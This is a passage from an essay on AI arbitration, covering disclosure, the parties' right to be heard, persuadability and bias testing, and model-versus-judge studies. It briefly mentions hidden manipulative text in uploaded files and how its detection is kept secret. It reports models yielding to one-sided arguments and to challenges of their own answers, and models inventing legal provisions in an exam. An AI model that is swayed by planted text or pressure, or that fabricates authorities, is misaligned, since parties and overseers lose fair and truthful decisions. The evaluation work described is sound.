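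Secrecy therefore protects the developer better than it protects the weaker party, who has few cases to experiment with. Telling both sides about the system's known tendencies would reduce that disadvantage. Some tailoring of submissions to the system is also harmless, since setting out dates and sums clearly for a machine makes them easier for a person to read too.

The case for secrecy is also much stronger for some items than for others. A developer's name, its ties to the parties and the model version reveal almost nothing a competitor could use. Instructions about the law, such as which party must prove a defect, should go to both parties because they may want to argue that the instructions are wrong. The precise method for detecting hidden text in an uploaded invoice should stay secret because publishing it would help people evade it.

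### Disclosure to an independent auditor

The institution could give an auditor who is bound by confidentiality the material that the parties cannot see: the system's full instructions, training examples and test results. The auditor would publish a summary and answer specific questions, such as whether the examples include disputes over acceptance by email and which side usually won them.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) says its AI Governance Committee oversees compliance, ethics and the model's outputs. An internal committee can catch mistakes early, but it belongs to the organisation that sells the service. Ciarb's guideline comes closer to outside scrutiny. It lets a tribunal appoint AI experts and, when a party challenges a tool as biased, consider the training data and ask the party using the tool for any bias audits. These provisions mainly concern the parties' tools, so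 an institution would have to extend them to its own system.

Cost would be a problem at first. Suppose an audit of one version costs $60,000. Over 30 cases, it would add $2,000 per case to the AAA's $2,500 fee. Over 300 cases, it would add $200. An institution could reasonably pay for early audits, since it expects to profit from later cases. Associations representing contractors and owners could jointly choose the auditor so that it does not depend on the institution's approval. The auditor would also disclose its own ties to the developer and to frequent users.

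For trade secrets, review by an auditor seems better than either full publication or trusting the developer. It does not work for an instruction that settles a legal question in the case, because a party cannot argue against a rule that only the auditor has read. The audit also covers only the version the auditor examined, which is another reason to keep the version fixed until the award.

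## The parties' right to be heard

A party that knows which model will draft the award still needs a chance to influence the result. The UNCITRAL Model Law (1985), which the United Nations commission on trade law wrote for countries to adopt, requires arbitrators to treat the parties equally and give each a full opportunity to present its case. If they don't, Article V(1)(b) of the New York Convention allows a court abroad to refuse to enforce the award. Poojary (2026), citing the English case *Minmetals v Ferco Steel*, notes in *The Double Edged Sword* that courts reserve this ground for a substantial loss of the right to be heard, not minor procedural faults.

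Lawyers now usually defend the right to be heard as a matter of fairness. An older justification is that a decision-maker who has heard both sides is more likely to decide correctly. That reason is at least as strong for an AI adjudicator, since the parties know the file better than anyone and have the most to gain from finding the system's mistakes.

### What can go wrong at each stage

A party must know the claims against it to answer them. A system that extracts claims from a file can change them. If a contractor claims $40,000 on the claim form and attaches an email that also mentions $1,200 in late-payment interest, the system might add the interest to the claim. The owner, who responded to the form, would not have addressed the interest. Both sides could prevent this by approving a fixed list of claims, with a rule that the draft decision may not award anything else.

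Each side must also be able to present evidence. The owner might upload 12 photographs and a builder's report. The system might fail to process the photographs, or it might reduce the report to "the owner's builder criticises the floor" and drop the measurement that shows how uneven the floor is. Under the American Arbitration Association's rules for its AI Arbitrator, the system "confirms each submission", but the rules do not specify whether this means that it received the files or that it read every page. A list of how many pages and images the system processed from each file would let the owner see whether it missed any.

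A party must then have a chance to respond to whatever the decision will rest on. According to Trans-Lex's *Arbitral due process*, a statement of principles common to many legal systems, each side should receive everything the other gives the tribunal, and any expert report or evidence the tribunal may rely on. A language model makes this harder because it also draws on what it learned in training. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of a tribunal that asks an AI tool to explain a technical term instead of asking the parties or their experts. In the refit dispute, a model might supply a standard tolerance of 3 millimetres for an uneven floor when the contract allowed 6.

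Law from outside the file raises the same problem. The AAA's rule confining both arbitrators to the parties' submissions covers "position, argument, and evidence" but not legal authority, which the rules list separately elsewhere. Read literally, the rule would let the system rely on a case that neither side cited. Aceris Law, an arbitration firm, advises that if AI suggests a new legal point that becomes material to the outcome, arbitrators should put it to the parties. English experience supports this advice. A speaker quoted by the Indian legal publisher SCC Online said the most common complaint in challenges under section 68 of the Arbitration Act is that a significant step was taken without letting the parties comment. Few challenges succeed, so the parties need the chance to comment before the award.

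Finally, the decision-maker must take the arguments into account, which is the hardest part to verify. A model's draft can restate a party's argument accurately and still reach the conclusion the model would have reached without it. The person who signs the decision may also not have read the file. That would breach the principle that whoever decides must hear the case, which a Quebec court has applied to an award made with AI.

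### Four protections in the invoice dispute

Suppose the owner emailed the contractor on the day of handover, "Thanks for finishing on time, it looks great", and complained about the floor three weeks later. The contractor argues that the owner accepted the work by sending that email. The contract gives the owner 12 months to report defects, but neither side mentions that clause because nobody has argued that the complaint came too late.

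The system summarises all this correctly and lists sensible issues: whether the owner accepted the work, whether the floor is defective and what relaying it would cost. The draft then awards the contractor the full $40,000 on the ground that an owner must report a visible defect within 14 days. The owner could not have caught this by correcting the summary, which contained no mistake. If the owner were shown the draft, they would point to the 12-month clause, and the human arbitrator could restore the $6,000 deduction.

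The table compares this protection with three others, using invented costs. These assume lawyers charge $300 an hour and each side spends half an hour checking a summary or list of issues, three hours on a draft and four on a short video hearing. The hearing also takes two hours of an arbitrator's time at $400 an hour.

| Protection | Error it could catch | Error it could miss | Cost to both sides | Business days added |
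| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correcting the summary | A missing photograph | The 14-day rule | $300 | 3 |
| Commenting on the issues | A question the system left out | A wrong answer to the right question | $300 | 3 |
| Commenting on the draft | The 14-day rule | A fact that neither side filed | $1,800 | 10 |
| Oral hearing before a human | A fact that neither side filed | A mistake that enters the draft later | $3,200 | 15 |

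Checking the summary takes little effort. Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) observes that parties often feel a judge or arbitrator did not understand their evidence or arguments, and this step also lets them find out in time to correct it. Quinn Emanuel considers the AAA's process perhaps more transparent than its ordinary arbitration for this reason. That is a fair view of how the process handles the file, but not of the legal analysis, which the parties do not see.

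Letting the parties comment on every draft would be expensive in a dispute of this size. It would cost $1,800 a case, so it would have to prevent a $6,000 error in 30% of cases to pay for itself. If the disputed deduction were $90,000 and the cost stayed the same, preventing an error in 2% of cases would be enough. Inviting comments would also reopen the argument, because the loser will nearly always object to something and the winner will have to reply.

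A narrower version would provide most of the benefit in small disputes. Before signing, the human arbitrator would list any fact, legal rule or authority in the draft that neither side had raised, and the parties would have three business days to respond to those points alone. In many cases the list would be empty and add no delay. Here it would have one entry, the 14-day rule. But the arbitrator has to notice the new point, and a legal rule stated without a citation is easy to overlook. The list also wouldn't reveal the draft's misreading of an email both sides had discussed.

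An oral hearing works differently because the arbitrator can ask about facts that neither party thought to include in its filings. If the arbitrator asked what the owner had seen before writing the handover email, the owner might explain that boxes of stock covered half the floor, and the contractor could answer on the spot. If the system then drafts the award, it needs a record of both answers, and the person who heard them should sign the award.

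Under Article 24(1) of the Model Law, a party can insist on a hearing unless the parties have agreed not to have one. The AAA's AI rules do not provide for hearings, and opting in to a documents-only process would probably count as such an agreement. A human arbitrator might be able to arrange a call under the rule that covers situations not addressed elsewhere, but a party could not demand one. A reasonable compromise would allow a short video hearing if a party identifies a factual question that the documents leave open.

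### How easily arguments sway a model

A hearing is pointless if nothing the parties say can change the result, but an adjudicator who always sides with the more polished advocate favors whichever party can afford better representation. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, a 2026 study by Oisin Suttle and David Lillis, measured where language models fall between these extremes.

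They took 15 appeals in which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. A dissent suggests that competent lawyers could reasonably decide the case either way. Four models acted as advocates: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each argued both sides of every case, and together they wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words each. In each trial, a judge model read the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, written by different advocates and presented in random order. The researchers ran 24,000 trials with 20 judge set-ups, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

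Each advocate was randomly assigned to either side, so each would win about half the time before a judge unaffected by advocacy. The judge's persuadability for a pair of advocates is |m₁ − m₂| / 2n, where m₁ and m₂ are the number of trials each advocate won out of n. This score measures how far their win rates are from 50%, so if one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the score is 0.25. Averaged over all pairs, the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 depending on the judge, which means the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time on average.

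The table shows five of the judge set-ups. The first two columns of results come from the main experiment, using arguments written without a summary of what the real lawyers had argued. The other columns come from follow-up tests, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro.

| Judge model | Stronger advocate wins, average | Best advocate beats weakest | Winner changes when order is reversed | Model changes its answer after a one-sided argument |
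| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5-nano seems the least swayed by advocacy in the first two columns, probably because it could not tell the arguments apart. It reversed most of its decisions when the same arguments appeared in the opposite order. The larger commercial models showed a modest advocate effect and resisted one-sided arguments, which suggests that they were forming their own view of the case.

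Some of the changes after reordering may be random. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs of the same prompt could differ in up to about 15% of cases (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). Its answers changed in 11% of cases after reordering, which is within that range. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so randomness would explain changes in at most about 6% of cases. Its answers changed in 18%, so order probably did affect them. An institution could run each case in both orders and alert the human reviewer if the results differ.

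Being persuaded by a better legal point is desirable, and the study found some evidence that the judge models were. In all eight comparisons, an advocate model that had seen the arguments from the real case won more often than not against the same model without them. Its win rates ranged from 51% to 68%, but only one of the differences was statistically significant on its own. Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the judge models did. The judge models consistently found GPT-4o least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 pairs, so their ratings are a weak standard for deciding which arguments deserved to win.

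The study's largest gap is that no human judges decided the same cases. A good lawyer presumably improves a client's chances before a human judge too, and nobody can tell from these results whether 60% is better or worse than the figure for human judges. The experiment also used close legal questions with settled facts, whereas many invoice disputes have a clear answer or depend on evidence. The AI Arbitrator was not among the models tested, and developers have since released stronger ones.

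In a follow-up test relevant to letting parties comment on a draft, the researchers showed each model its own earlier answer, followed by an argument for the opposite result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 55% of trials, compared with 11% when it saw the argument without its earlier answer. GPT-5.1 changed its answer less often when shown its earlier answer, in 11% of trials compared with 17%. An owner's objection to a draft could therefore succeed or fail because of a model's tendency to give in or stand firm. Objections should go to the human reviewer together with the other side's reply. If the system has to redraft, it should start afresh with both the objection and the reply, because Suttle and Lillis found that having two opposing parties largely removed the tendency to agree with the user.

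### When one side is better at using AI

If the side with the better-written submissions wins 60% of close disputes instead of 50%, good writing is worth an average of $600 in a close dispute over $6,000. That would easily pay for a better drafting tool. The contractor, who may arbitrate several times a year, can spread the cost over many cases, while the owner may never need the tool again.

Linna and Linna doubt that access to models will give large law firms an advantage over small ones, because everyone can buy the same leading systems. They expect a bigger advantage from private collections of past arbitrations, which firms can search for examples and feed into their models. AI can also help the weaker side. Linna and Linna cite a system for high-volume litigation that cut the time a junior lawyer needed to respond to a complaint from 16 hours to three or four minutes. An owner who could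 never have afforded a lawyer may be better off with an ordinary chatbot than with no help, even if the contractor has a stronger system.

Knowing how to write for a particular adjudicator is a separate advantage. The law firm Dechert recommends clear headings, exhibits in a logical order and short position statements, which any party can provide. Other habits may help with one model and hurt with another. In the persuadability study, the side that made more separate points won 59% of the time when one version of Qwen3-8B was the adjudicator, but 43% when it was one version of Gemini 3 Pro. The advocates differed in other ways too, so the number of points may not be the cause, but a party who knew the pattern would still try to use it.

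Practice on the AAA's Resolution Simulator may also help some parties more than others. According to the American Arbitration Association (2026), the simulator is meant for a single party and bases its decision on that user's submissions and feedback. A contractor who enters only its own argument may get a misleadingly good result, since some models in the study were swayed by most one-sided arguments. A lawyer would know to enter the owner's best case as well. The AAA could reduce this advantage by giving both parties the same number of free runs and prompting each to include the other side's strongest points.

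The law tolerates differences in resources, but Poojary argues that a technological gap should count as a breach of procedural fairness when one side's tools give it an informational advantage that the other cannot replicate, and the advantage affects how the parties find, organise or use important evidence within the deadlines. This is persuasive if the contractor has a private AI index to the 20,000 pages of site records it files and the owner has 10 business days to answer. The arbitrator could extend the deadline or order the contractor to share the index. The argument is less persuasive if the contractor's submission is just better written. Parties have always been free to hire better lawyers, and a court would rarely find that the owner had been unable to present a case for that reason alone.

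Institutions can do more than courts here. They can set the same length limit for both sides and offer unrepresented owners a plain form for entering the date of each event, the relevant document and the sum in dispute. They must also screen every submission for text meant to manipulate the system.

### Why document cases are easier to start with

In a documents-only case, the system, the parties and the human reviewer all have the same material. If the draft misquotes an email, anyone with the file can prove it. Mayer Brown notes that limiting the system to these cases excludes disputes that depend on witness testimony or credibility, and Dechert reports that the AAA considers its tool "not suitable" for disputes with live witnesses or complex factual issues.

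Suppose the contractor's foreman insists that the owner walked over the bare floor and approved it, and the owner denies the conversation took place. The AI could compare their written statements for contradictions, but one of them may be lying consistently. A questioner can ask the foreman where the owner stood, who else was there and why nobody wrote it down, and follow up on a hesitant answer. A model could generate such questions, but somebody would need to test whether it can identify which answers to pursue. The human reviewer would also have to attend the questioning or watch a recording to check the draft's finding on who was truthful, which would use up much of the time the AI saved.

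When the evidence is too weak to settle a factual dispute, even after all the questions, the burden of proof determines who loses. Linna and Linna warn that an AI system could bypass this protection by choosing the more plausible story without applying the rule correctly. If the owner has to prove that the floor was uneven at handover and has only undated photographs, he or she may have to lose on that point even if the system rates the owner's story as slightly more plausible.

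Credibility can become an issue even when the parties have chosen a documents-only process. In a building dispute, for example, the owner may claim that someone altered an email, or the contractor may say that the photographs show a different room. If the documents cannot settle such a question and the answer could change the award, the institution should arrange a hearing or move the case to a human arbitrator before the AI system drafts anything.

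## Testing accuracy, consistency and bias

A misquoted email is easy to prove from the file, but it is harder to check who should have won. Two good arbitrators could review the same handover email and photographs and disagree about whether the owner accepted the floor. A tester therefore has no agreed correct award to compare against, but can still measure a good deal about how the system performs.

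### What testers can measure without an agreed answer

Most disputed cases contain some questions with settled answers, such as whether the refit contract gives the owner 12 months to report defects, or whether a cited case exists. A tester can count errors on these questions. Models were already good at some of this work in 2025. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, checked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the formal requirements of 101 Polish procurement appeals, such as whether the appellant had notified the public body. Its average accuracy on the yes-or-no items was 98.6%. But an AI arbitrator could get every such item right and still decide the dispute over the floor wrongly.

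For the contested part, the tester can ask several experts to decide the same files separately and then compare the system with them. The benchmark is how often the experts agree with each other. Suppose three construction arbitrators read 100 files, and any two of them pick the same winner in about 82. A system that agrees with each of them 82% of the time is behaving much like a fourth arbitrator, while an agreement rate of 65% would need explaining.

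Sometimes the experts disagree so much that the benchmark is useless. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three people score models' answers on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Their agreement on the answers' comprehensiveness was 0.09, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A model can also match the average human answer but vary much less than people do. Courts decide many disputes over contracts, accidents and rented property by asking what a "reasonable person" would do, as Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) explains. The Duke law professor Christopher Buccafusco and colleagues put 25 such questions to people and chatbots in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026). The chatbots' answers differed from people's by a statistically significant amount on 23 questions, but the gap was very large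 on only four. The bigger difference was in the spread, because the models' answers clustered tightly where people's varied widely. If 100 builders would tolerate anything from 2 to 12 millimetres of unevenness and a model always answers 5, its answer may be a fair average, but the losing party will see more certainty than builders have as a group.

Stability is easier to measure, because the tester only has to rerun the same case. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) did this with 259 disputed outcomes on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. An outside body called UMA had already resolved them. Each model judged every dispute three times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Max were very stable in more than 95% of disputes, and their majority answers matched UMA's decision 88 to 90% of the time. An older search version of GPT-4o matched it 71% of the time.

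A system can give the same answer on every rerun and still be wrong, for example because it always prefers whichever side it reads first. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) evaluated 21 models as graders of other models' work and found that high consistency between runs often masked a severe bias of this kind. To find such a bias, testers have to change something that should not affect the result and check whether the result changes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) swapped the order of the two answers that a model was comparing. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, reversed 32% of its verdicts, and the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7 reversed 14.7%. Neither study used legal cases, but the experiment on how easily arguments sway a model found order effects of a similar size in appeals.

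### How to run a paired test

A paired test applies the same idea to the parties. The tester writes two versions of a case that differ in one legally irrelevant fact and checks whether the system treats them alike. For the refit dispute, the procedure could work as follows.

1. Lawyers choose the fact to change and confirm that it is irrelevant under the law that applies. The contractor's surname is. The contractor's size may not be, if a statute protects people who deal with large companies.
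2. The tester takes a few hundred varied files and makes two versions of each, in which the contractor is called Smith or Kowalski. The name has to change everywhere, including email addresses, file names and the sign in the photograph.
3. Before running anything, the tester writes down what will count as a difference: a different winner, a sum that differs by more than 5%, or a refusal to decide one version.
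4. The system decides each version in a fresh session, with the same model version and instructions. The tester also runs some identical copies, to learn how often the result changes by chance.
5. The tester counts the pairs in which only Smith won and the pairs in which only Kowalski won.

Suppose the winner stays the same in 180 of 200 pairs. Of the other 20, the contractor wins 15 only as Smith and 5 only as Kowalski. If the name made no difference, each of these 20 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The name therefore probably matters. The contractor wins 5 percentage points less often as Kowalski than as Smith ((15 − 5) / 200).

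Swapping roles needs more care than swapping names. If Smith and Kowalski are both building firms, the tester can exchange them throughout, so that Kowalski brings Smith's claim with Smith's evidence. Kowalski should then receive whatever award Smith received. If the tester exchanges a contractor with a shop owner, a changed result could be correct, because the law may give them different duties and make a different side prove the defect. To test whether a system favours whoever files first, the tester should use cases in which the evidence is clear enough that the burden of proof does not matter.

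*LLMs on Trial* (2025) varied facts about the parties and the procedure in Chinese court cases and found significant bias in 14 of 15 models. Some of the bias concerned facts that Chinese judgments rarely mention, such as a party's sexual orientation, so cleaning up the court records used in training would probably not have removed it. A tester who tries 100 irrelevant facts and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each should expect about five alarms even from a perfectly fair system. This is presumably why the study also tested whether each model had more alarms than chance would produce. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the finding is a reason to test a current system but little evidence of how that system would perform.

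Testers can borrow some precautions from work outside law. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models pairs of matching prompts about international conflicts, with the countries swapped. If a model refused to answer for only one of the two countries, the study counted that as unequal treatment. The grader was an Anthropic model, and none of the tested models came from Anthropic, so it never scored a model from its own family. Two people also assessed 50 pairs without seeing the grader's scores.

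A tendency to favour one side is weaker evidence of bias than a failed paired test. *DRAssist* (2025) tested models from the GPT, Mistral and Llama families on domain-name disputes, and all of them tended to pick the complainant as the stronger party. This is a fair criticism of those models because the study compared their choices with the real outcomes. Without that comparison, the complainants might simply have had better claims.

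Outsiders may be able to run paired tests on the system behind the AI Arbitrator through the American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator. A researcher could enter the Smith and Kowalski files and compare the results, if the terms of use and the price allow a few hundred runs. Matching results would not show that the awards are right, because a system that wrongly applied a 14-day limit to every owner's complaint would treat Smith and Kowalski identically.

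### Two experiments with US federal judges

The best-known comparisons between models and judges come from Eric Posner and Shivam Saran at the University of Chicago. They reused experiments that other researchers had run on real judges, so they had a human baseline without recruiting anyone.

In *Judge AI*, published in January 2025, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The model read the facts, the law and the earlier decision, and then had to affirm or reverse. The researchers varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. This produced four versions of the case, which 31 US federal judges had decided in the original experiment.

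Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved like the model. Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a blog post that the model Claude drafted and they lightly edited. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

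The experiment split 31 judges across four versions, with about eight judges in each, so it gives only a rough idea of how judges behave. It also covers only one appeal, whose facts are very different from those of a shop refit.

The second experiment used GPT-5 and a more ordinary problem. Two people from the same state have a car accident in another state, and the court has to decide which state's law applies. The French technology site Developpez gives a detailed account in *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*. The researchers varied three things, which made eight versions:

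- The court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a firm rule, under which the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a looser standard, which looks for the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Here that meant the state where both people lived.
- The accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska.
- The more sympathetic party was the plaintiff or the defendant.

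So if the accident happened in Kansas and both drivers lived in Nebraska, a judge in Wyoming should have applied Kansas law and a judge in South Dakota should have applied Nebraska law. The 61 federal judges in the original experiment applied the correct law in 52% of cases, close to chance, while GPT-5 did so every time. Sympathy had no statistically significant effect on either. *AI jako soudce*, published in the Czech magazine Computertrends in February 2026, also lists the scores of the other models that Posner and Saran tested.

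| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so within four months its models went from doing about as well as a coin toss on this problem to a perfect score. Any test of a legal AI system goes out of date quickly, especially if the result is bad.

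The gap between GPT-5's perfect score and the judges' 52% is too large to be chance, since with 61 judges the margin of error on their score is about 12 or 13 percentage points either way. But GPT-5 was tested on only eight versions of one accident. Running those eight many times could show that it handles them consistently, but wouldn't test it on any new legal problem. The judges also lacked the law clerks who would normally research such a point for them.

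### When a departure from the law is not a mistake

Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge. Computertrends summarises their view as follows: legal standards, unlike firm rules, leave judges some discretion, so apparent inconsistency may be a deliberate effort to avoid a result that seems morally or socially wrong. They made the same argument about the first experiment, in a passage that the US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes. They wrote that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. They added that a model that decides like a student must be a worse judge, unless students are better judges than professionals. In April 2026, Posner asked an audience whether they would want law students to be judges, the University of Chicago Law School reported.

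The argument about students assumes that whatever experienced judges do differently is an improvement, which is the point in dispute. Experience could also teach a judge to trust first impressions of a defendant, and many lawyers would say it is plainly wrong to let sympathy decide an appeal on a point of law.

In the choice-of-law results, the discretion argument could explain some departures under South Dakota's standard, but it does much less to excuse the judges who got Wyoming's firm rule wrong. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is also hard to interpret because Wyoming's rule always pointed to the place of the accident and South Dakota's standard always pointed to the drivers' home. A judge who preferred one of those answers, or thought one state's law gave a fairer result, would appear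 to be responding to whether the law was a rule or a standard.

Strict rule-following looks more attractive in arbitration than in a war crimes appeal. If the contract gives the owner 12 months to report a defect, an arbitrator who cuts this to three weeks because the contractor seems decent takes away something both sides agreed to. Discretion matters more when the contract uses a loose term, such as "a reasonable standard of workmanship". Scoring the system against one correct answer on such a term measures its agreement with whoever wrote the answer. It is better to report an error rate for fixed rules and, separately, a rate of agreement with experts for loose standards.

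### The Polish exam

AI did much worse in a 2025 Polish test that required models to write a judgment. Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts, and its members must pass an exam. Karp and colleagues gave three models that year's exam after the human candidates had finished. The team did not know the questions in advance, kept to the same time limits and submitted whatever the models produced on a single run. Unlike the human candidates, the models could search statutes and past rulings. The official examiners marked the written judgments, and the researchers separately had GPT-4o mark them using the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

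| Model | Multiple-choice test | Judgment, marked by the examiners | Judgment, marked by GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 37 out of 100 | 88 out of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% | 30 out of 100 | 90 out of 100 |
| Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model | 70% | 8 out of 100 | 85 out of 100 |

The pass mark for the judgment was 50. Claude's 40% on the multiple-choice test is misleading because usage limits let it submit only 30 of 50 answers, 20 of which were right. The written results are harder to discount. All three models scored zero out of 30 for their use of legal provisions, although GPT-4o, marking the same criterion, gave each of them 28. The models cited articles that did not exist or did not apply, and GPT-4.1 invented a legal issue.

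Claude's decision was largely correct, but its reasoning was not, so a test that compared only which party won would have missed almost all of the examiners' objections. The examiners also admitted that the judgments had seemed legally sound at first glance, so a quick human check could miss such errors. The examiners may have made mistakes too, since the study reports that, in the same case, they faulted Claude for naming one adjudicator instead of three and GPT-4.1 for naming several instead of one.

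The Polish results and GPT-5's perfect score come from different tasks and different models. Choosing between Kansas and Nebraska law is a far smaller task than writing a judgment under Polish procurement law, and GPT-4.1, the best of the three models tested in Poland, scored 50% on the choice-of-law problem. The Polish exam is decent evidence that nobody should have let a mid-2025 model write judgments for the Chamber unsupervised. It provides very little evidence about systems built on late-2026 models, and one of these should be tested on the next exam paper.

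The warning about AI graders has held up better. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4, and compared an AI grader with a legal expert and two students who marked the answers blind. The AI grader was too harsh, judging 8.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer, compared with 41.8% for the human team. In the human rights study from August, the graders were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They agreed with one another about which answers were better, but their scores correlated only weakly with the human consensus (0.16 to 0.33). This may be partly because the humans did not agree much among themselves. An institution that wants to know how good its awards are still needs lawyers to read them.

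### Arbitrus and the meaning of zero failures

Arbitrus.ai, whose software issues final awards on its own, comes from an American company, Fortuna Arbitration. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, its makers, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), describe the system as a combination of language models, older machine-learning methods and training with human feedback. They advertise a flat price of $10,000 in place of the $100,000 they say an arbitration costs. They also say the system already performs as well as human arbitrators.

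To support this, they ran it on 100 hypothetical disputes and graded the opinions. They report no hallucinations, no incomplete responses and two ungrounded sources. It is unclear how reassuring a count of zero is in a sample of 100.

Suppose the system fails in a share *p* of all cases. The chance that it gets through one case without failing is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it gets through *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

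(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*.

| Cases without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

Finding no hallucinated authorities in 100 test cases is compatible with their appearing in up to 3% of awards. That risk may be tolerable in a single invoice dispute, but across the 12,500 Uber claims that JAMS once faced, it would mean up to 375 awards with a hallucinated authority. The two ungrounded sources found in 100 cases put the upper limit for that error at about 6% of awards, if they occurred in different opinions.

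The rule holds only if the cases are independent and representative. If the 100 disputes were ten basic stories with the names and sums changed, the effective sample size would be closer to ten than to 100, and the upper limit would be about 26%.

Hypothetical cases are also unlikely to be representative. People who invent disputes usually include the facts that matter and leave out the rest. A real file may contain a sideways scan of the contract, four email chains that repeat each other, an undated photograph and perhaps an altered page. The parties may also forget to make their best argument. If one real file in five has a problem of this sort and the system fails in 10% of those, it will fail in 2% of real cases for this reason. Testing it on hypotheticals without such problems would not reveal these failures, however many were used.

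The three headline figures also do not measure whether Arbitrus matches human arbitrators, which is what its makers most want to show. An opinion can be complete, cite only real cases and still award the money to the wrong side. Supporting the claim would require human arbitrators to decide the same disputes, and reviewers to compare the opinions without knowing which came from the software. Gandall and colleagues run or helped to build the company, and they use their paper's title to ask readers to buy the product. Their test is a reasonable first check on a prototype, but it is not enough to justify final awards that no human reads.

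### From old files to live cases

A better programme would start with real disputes that arbitrators have already decided. The tester gives the system the parties' submissions without the award, then compares the system's draft with the award. The test cases must not have been used to build or train the system. The AAA built the AI Arbitrator from its own past awards, so unless it set some aside at the start, it needs newer ones. The safest choice is a case decided after the developer finished training the model, since the result cannot have been in the training data.

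*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued merits case in the US Supreme Court term that began in October 2025, after all four models had been released. The models predicted some things surprisingly well, but the usual measures overstated their performance. This often happens when one side wins most of the cases. For example, suppose claimants won 70 of 100 past cases. A program that always picked the claimant would score 70% without using any information about the cases. Testers should report how much a system improves on that score.

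The original arbitrator in an old file may have been wrong. When the system disagrees with the award, two or three experienced arbitrators should read the file and both answers without being told which is the system's.

The next step is shadow testing, in which the system runs on current cases that humans decide, and its output doesn't affect the result. In the refit dispute, the contractor and the owner would have an ordinary arbitration. The system would receive the same submissions on the same day, and its draft would stay sealed until the human arbitrator had signed the award. This catches faults that don't appear in a cleaned-up archive, such as failed uploads and late replies. If the AAA has 300 documents-only construction cases a year, it could in principle test the system on all of them, rather than only on the few whose parties opt in, since those cases may not be typical. The parties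 would still have to be told and to agree to the use of their confidential documents.

Suppose the system and the arbitrators pick different winners, or very different sums, in 45 of 300 cases. A blind panel of three prefers the arbitrator's result in 25, prefers the system's in 12 and finds both defensible in 8. The system then has at least 25 probable errors (8.3%) and the arbitrators have at least 12 (4%). The panel should also read a random sample of perhaps 50 of the 255 cases in which both agreed, because a human and a machine can misread the same email. If each panel member spends two hours on each of the 95 files at $400 an hour, the review costs $228,000. This is a lot for one institution, but it comes to $76 per case if spread over 3,000 later cases.

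Shadow testing cannot measure how seeing the AI's draft first affects an arbitrator. An arbitrator may accept an error in a finished draft that they would have caught working alone, so good results in shadow testing may not hold when a human reviews the AI's drafts.

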